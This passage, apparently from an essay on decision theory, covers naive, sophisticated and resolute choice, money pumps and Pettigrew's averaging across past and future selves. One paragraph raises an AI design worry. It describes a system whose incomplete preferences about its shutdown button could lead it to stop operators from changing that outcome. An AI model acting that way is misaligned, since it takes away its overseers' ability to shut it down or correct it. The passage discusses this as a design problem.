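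An agent can still abandon a correct criterion without violating the thesis, because the thesis excludes only false beliefs. Tomas could have suspended judgement about transitivity and kept transitive preferences out of habit. Field describes "innocent agents" who do everything rationality requires without having a view about what that is. The thesis is also restricted to a priori truths, so the ketchup shopper does not violate it if she stops ranking the other brands because of a factual mistake about how often the shop runs out of brand A.

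Titelbaum raises the possibility that even uncertainty about some a priori truths is a rational error. If this applies to decision rules, the gardener was already making an error when she had a credence of 0.2 in the wrong one. Averaging wouldn't make her fully rational. At best, it would be a reasonable trade-off between errors while her doubt lasted.

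## How can an agent plan if its criteria may change?

Mira accepts transitivity today, but she has seen Tomas give it up because of the coffee cups and may expect to do the same. She would then have to carry out her current plans under different criteria. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have studied an easier version of this problem, in which the agent expects only her tastes to change.

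### Three ways through one tree

Ulysses will soon sail past an island where sirens sing. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, which would be somewhat humiliating but would get him home to Ithaca. Or he can sail unrestrained, hear the song, and then choose between sailing home and staying on the island for good. Now, he would most like to sail home unrestrained, and he would rather go home tied up than stay on the island. But he knows that the song will change his tastes and make him want to stay.

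The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses this story to introduce three approaches to such trees:

| Approach | How Ulysses reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | He sets off on the path he now likes best and assumes he will follow it | He sails unrestrained and stays on the island |
| Sophisticated | He predicts his choice at the island, then picks the best outcome he can still reach | He reaches Ithaca tied to the mast |
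| Resolute | He picks the path he now likes best and sticks to it | He sails unrestrained and goes home |

The economist Robert Strotz started the modern discussion in the 1950s. Spohn writes in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that Strotz considered changes the agent foresees with certainty, and especially wanted to show how much damage short-sighted planning does. In 1976 Peter Hammond generalised the problem by giving the agent an arbitrary preference relation at each point of choice. Sophisticated choice solves such decision trees by backward induction. The agent starts with the last choices, which she can predict without looking further ahead, and works back to the first.

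*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated planners choose the same plan for spending over time, and a single unchanging utility function represents that plan.

Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in a 1990 book, but it isn't clear that Ulysses can use it. If he wants to stay once he hears the song, it's hard to say what choosing to leave would mean. If he would leave because he cares about keeping to his plans, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and he doesn't prefer staying after all. Spohn is more sympathetic to resolute choice, but points out that it makes sense only if all the choosers in the decision tree are stages of one person, because one player in a game can't commit another.

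### Trading down

Now suppose a criterion changes too. Ruth has a €50 voucher for the Afghan restaurant (A). She prefers it to a €45 voucher for the same restaurant (A-minus), and she used to prefer both to a voucher for the Bangladeshi one (B). Then she stops accepting completeness as a criterion and, on reflection, has no view about how B compares with A or A-minus. She could also have stopped having a view about this without changing the criteria she accepts, for instance after a suggestion that went against her tastes.

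A dealer offers Ruth B in exchange for A. She doesn't think B is worse, so she accepts. Later the dealer offers her A-minus in exchange for B, and she accepts for the same reason. She has lost €5 worth of food and gained nothing.

If Ruth's preferences were complete and transitive, this couldn't happen. She would accept the first swap only if B ≽ A and the second only if A-minus ≽ B. By transitivity, A-minus ≽ A, which contradicts her preference for A over A-minus. A defender of completeness can therefore describe Ruth's swaps as a kind of money pump. But the stamp collector with cyclic preferences wanted to make every swap, while Ruth merely had no objection to hers and could have refused either one.

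Ruth can protect herself by taking her past choices into account. After giving up A for B, she refuses to trade B for anything worse than A. A rule discussed in connection with *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* has the same effect. The agent picks one of several plans that she can't compare, then acts as if she had complete preferences that agree with it. If Ruth plans to end up with B, she treats B as at least as good as A, and therefore as better than A-minus.

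Being resolute is easier for Ruth than for Ulysses. If Ulysses sails home, he acts against what he wants at that point, but Ruth has no preference between B and A-minus, so she can keep B without going against any preference.

However, Ruth's choices now depend on her history. Someone else with the same preferences might have been given B, and could swap it for A-minus without breaking any plan. Resolute choice therefore violates separability, the condition that a choice should depend only on the part of the decision tree still ahead. Ruth also has to remember that she once had A.

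Another drawback is that, after Ruth has picked a plan, she acts like someone with no gaps in her preferences. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raised this as a problem for designing AI systems. The reader wanted a system that could not compare its shutdown button being pressed with the button being left alone. Under the rule, the system would settle on one of these outcomes and then stop its operators from changing that outcome.

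Some philosophers instead accept the loss, and say it isn't always irrational to make a series of choices knowing that another available series would turn out better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* limits the puzzle to agents with lasting concerns that their choices serve badly. A transformation might leave someone without such concerns, and then inconsistency over time may be inevitable. Ruth does have a lasting concern, because she preferred A to A-minus throughout.

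### A dealer who keeps coming back

Tomas has a worse problem if he abandons acyclicity and comes to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose he holds A, would pay up to €1 to get the voucher he prefers in any of these pairs, and meets a dealer who charges 10 cents a swap. If Tomas is naive, he swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, ending up with A again but 30 cents poorer, like the stamp collector.

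Foresight helps Tomas if the dealer leaves after the first refusal. He can predict that if he holds B, he will swap it for A. So when he holds C, he refuses B, because accepting it would mean ending with A, which he likes less than C. He stops at C after paying 10 cents.

But suppose the dealer makes exactly three visits, whatever Tomas does, and each time offers the voucher he prefers to the one he has. Tomas works backwards:

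1. On the third visit he will accept, whichever voucher he holds.
2. If he still holds A on the second visit, refusing means ending with C, and accepting means holding C and ending with B. He prefers B, so he will accept. The same reasoning applies if he holds B or C.
3. On the first visit he holds A. Refusing means making the other two swaps and ending with B. Accepting means making all three and ending with A. He prefers A, so he accepts.

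Tomas foresees every step and still pays 30 cents to end up with the voucher he had.

McClennen objects to arguments like this one. He argues that an agent becomes a money pump only if she reasons by backward induction, and that there is no reason to think its conclusions are relevant to offers of this kind. He infers that an agent suffers no practical disadvantage if she gives up independence or the condition that a choice should not depend on irrelevant alternatives.

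This defence is less convincing for Tomas's cycle. He can see that refusing three times would leave him with A and save him 30 cents. But on the third visit he would have to refuse a voucher he prefers to his own, even after paying the dealer's price. That takes the kind of resoluteness that was doubtful for Ulysses, whereas the kind Ruth has is enough for her.

### Predicting someone who doesn't maximise

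A sophisticated chooser first predicts her final choice, which is easy if her later self has a best option. Suppose Mira, who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, can either book a table at B now or wait until tomorrow and choose from all three. She expects to have Tomas's cyclic preferences by then. She will like each restaurant less than one of the others, so she can't predict her choice by asking which one she will like best.

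She might know that she settles such questions by comparing two restaurants and then comparing the winner with the third. The order then determines the result:

| First comparison | Winner | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | A | C |
| B with C | B | A |
| C with A | C | B |

Mira can get the dinner she now wants by leaving herself a note to start with B and C. The note serves the same purpose as Ulysses' mast, but it works only if her later self follows it, and her later preferences don't guarantee that she will.

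Incomplete preferences raise a similar difficulty. Suppose tomorrow's Mira has two utility functions and no settled view where they disagree. One assigns 10 to A, 4 to B and 0 to C, and the other assigns 0 to A, 4 to B and 10 to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rules for choosing with preferences like these:

| Rule | What it permits tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Avoid an option if another is at least as good on every function and better on one | A, B or C |
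| Choose an option that is best on at least one function (Isaac Levi's constraint) | A or C |
| Choose the option with the highest minimum value | B |

The last two rules permit no option in common, so Mira can't predict her choice from her later preferences alone. She also has to know which rule she will use, and that could change too. Suppose she now values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. If she will use the cautious rule, waiting gets her B, the same as booking. If she will use Levi's constraint and is equally likely to choose A or C, waiting is worth 5 and booking is worth 6, so she should book. The constraint doesn't imply that A and C are equally likely, so Mira has to assume that separately.

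### Is the later self in a better position to choose?

Spohn argues that the standard models, which he calls global decision models, lack important information even when every later self is an ordinary maximiser. Each model is a tree that records, for every possible stage of the agent, her options, probabilities and utilities. If two situations have the same tree but call for different choices, no rule based only on the tree can be right. Spohn offers two pairs of such situations.

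In the first pair, a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a traveller's train is equally likely to leave at 8 or at 11. Each has a safe option, which is to take the treatment or to go to the station early. The utilities are the same in both cases:

| | Disease, or train at 8 | No disease, or train at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
| Skip the treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

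The safe option has an expected utility of 0 and the other has −4. The patient can have a test with a 25% chance of showing that she has the disease, a 25% chance of showing that she doesn't, and a 50% chance of showing nothing. If the traveller doesn't write down the times, he has a 25% chance of remembering only 8 o'clock, a 25% chance of remembering only 11, and a 50% chance of remembering both. Spohn thinks it is obvious that the patient should have the test and the traveller should write down the times, although the same model describes both cases.

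This pair is less convincing than it looks. The test is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, because whenever the patient becomes certain, she is right. For the traveller to have the same decision tree, he must forget 8 o'clock only if the train leaves at 11, and forget 11 o'clock only if it leaves at 8. Spohn admits that forgetting doesn't usually work like this. If what the traveller forgets has nothing to do with the timetable, he has a 25% chance of going late, which is worth −4 on average, so leaving the times unwritten is worth −1. He should then write them down even by his present probabilities. If he did always forget the wrong time, forgetting would be as useful as the test.

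The second pair concerns tastes, and Spohn's case is stronger here. In one example, someone reads a beautiful brochure late in the evening and wants to book a €3,000 holiday. She can decide now to book it in the morning, or she can sleep on it, with a 50% chance that she will no longer want to go. In the other, a tourist who doesn't want to buy anything is about to walk down a street full of hawkers. She can ignore them, or she can listen, with a 50% chance that they will talk her into buying something.

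If each woman assigns 1 to what she now prefers and 0 to the alternative, standing firm is worth 1 and leaving the matter open is worth 0.5. Under sophisticated choice, both women should therefore stand firm. Yet many people would sleep on the holiday decision and ignore the hawkers. Spohn suggests that the tree leaves out whether the agent considers her later situation superior or inferior for making the decision. She may trust herself more after a night's sleep and less under pressure from a salesman. Someone else might trust her judgement more in rare moments of excitement than on sober mornings. Spohn doesn't work out how to add such judgements to the model.

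Spohn concedes that describing the examples in more detail, until their trees differ, may save the standard models in these cases, but expects the problem to return with more sophisticated examples. Cadilhac and colleagues, who modelled the diner's discovery of turmeric, say that their model avoids Spohn's problems. The model uses default reasoning from partial information about preferences, which also helps an agent who cannot survey the whole tree.

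Spohn's point also applies to criteria. Mira might reject transitivity after a month of careful reading or after a sleepless night. A tree that records only her preferences and criteria at each stage could be the same in both cases, but she has reason to leave an important decision to her later self only in the first case. She can't judge this simply by whether her later self still accepts her present criteria, because then no change in them could count as an improvement.

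### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that an agent should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. She uses her present probabilities but averages the selves' utilities. If Uᵢ(s) is the utility that self i assigns to how things are in state s, the group's utility is

U(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ · Uᵢ(s)

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. She then maximises expected utility in the usual way. The weights can depend on how closely each self is connected to the present one, for instance through memories, shared values, or sacrifices from which the present self benefits.

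In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and police work offers very little of it. But the police training would probably lead her to value conformity even more, and the job would then suit her very well. Suppose these are her utilities, where each later self is the one that the job in question would produce:

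| Job | Aneri now | Aneri later |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 8 | 8 |
| Police officer | 2 | 9 |

With equal weights, the police job scores (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 and the conservation job scores 8. If the present self has weight α and the later self has weight 1 − α, the police job scores higher only if 2α + 9(1 − α) > 8. This requires α to be below 1/7, so the later self would have to count more than six times as much as the present one. These weighted averages are meaningful only if both selves' utilities are on the same scale.

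Suppose the later police officer doesn't have settled values, and her view of the job is represented by a set of utility functions that assign it values from 9 to 16. Pettigrew suggests averaging each possible sequence of utility functions separately and keeping the whole set of results. With equal weights, the police job then gets anything from 5.5 to 9, which doesn't settle whether it is better than the conservation job, even though Aneri's present preference is clear. If her present self has a weight above 4/7, the conservation job comes out better on every average, so the weights also determine how much the later self's lack of a settled view matters.

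Averaging fails altogether if the later self's preferences are cyclic. Suppose she prefers patrols to desk work, desk work to training recruits, and training recruits to patrols. No utility function or set of functions can represent this cycle, just as none could represent Tomas's. Aneri could give her later self no weight, but that would exclude the later self because of her criteria. Aneri could instead replace the cycle with the nearest transitive ranking, but that would correct preferences in which the later self sees no mistake.

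The theory could combine the selves' preferences instead of their utilities. Pettigrew rejects this, partly because Arrow's theorem about voting applies to it. Another problem is that two selves may agree about an option for entirely different reasons, and combining only their preferences would preserve this superficial agreement.

The problem is less visible when the later self gives up only independence. She might make the Allais choices and still assign a utility to every prize, so Aneri can include those utilities in the average. But the resulting plan maximises expected utility and therefore satisfies independence, whatever weight the later self has. Pettigrew considers a theory by Lara Buchak that adds a function for the agent's attitude to risk. Averaging the selves' risk functions might give the later self's attitude some influence, but Pettigrew leaves open whether this is the right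 way to combine them.

### Old standards and new ones

Pettigrew gives weight to the values of later selves because neither the old nor the new values seem to be a fair basis for the decision on their own. If Aneri judges the police job only by her present values, it makes no difference that she would come to love it. But a job could count as a good choice just because it would change her enough, if she judges it only by the values it would give her.

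The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about judging nudges (attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them) by whether people approve of them afterwards. A nudge towards a transformative experience may pass this test only because it changed the values by which the person judges it. The same worry applies to changes in consistency criteria. A course that persuades its students to give up completeness may leave them glad they took it, and so may a course that persuades them to accept it.

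New standards can also count against whichever option an agent chooses. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist's answer is that only her attitudes towards a life while she is leading it matter, so she should compare married life as she would judge it when married with single life as she would judge it when single. She can't make this comparison if, in one of those lives, she would be unable to say even roughly how good her life is. A life with incomplete preferences may therefore be hard to judge from within, though someone can be unable to rank two restaurants and still be sure that her life is going well.

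Money-pump arguments seem to work without a choice between Ruth's old and new standards. She prefers A to A-minus both before and after she gives up completeness, so by either standard she would have done better to keep A. But this is an objection to her pair of swaps, not her new criteria, because she can leave her preferences incomplete and still refuse the second swap.

Pettigrew also denies that being open to exploitation makes someone irrational. A person might pay a little in the morning for a ticket to *Hamilton* instead of taking a free one to *In the Heights*, then change her mind in the afternoon and pay again to switch. She could have had the *In the Heights* ticket for free, but if this proved her irrational, any change of preference would be irrational too. She may never meet anyone who makes these offers, and no other preferences would guide her better in every decision she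 might face. Aneri is open to the same kind of exploitation if she always gives most weight to her current self. Early in her police training she might pay for a post with more autonomy, and years later pay to leave it.

She could avoid this by giving all her selves the same weight throughout her life. Pettigrew objects that she would then have to choose on behalf of distant selves whose values and memories she barely shares, and might feel alienated from her own decisions. A defender of completeness could add that the theatregoer is a poor model for Ruth. The theatregoer pays twice because her preferences changed between the two offers, while Ruth can lose her €5 in an afternoon without changing her mind about anything.
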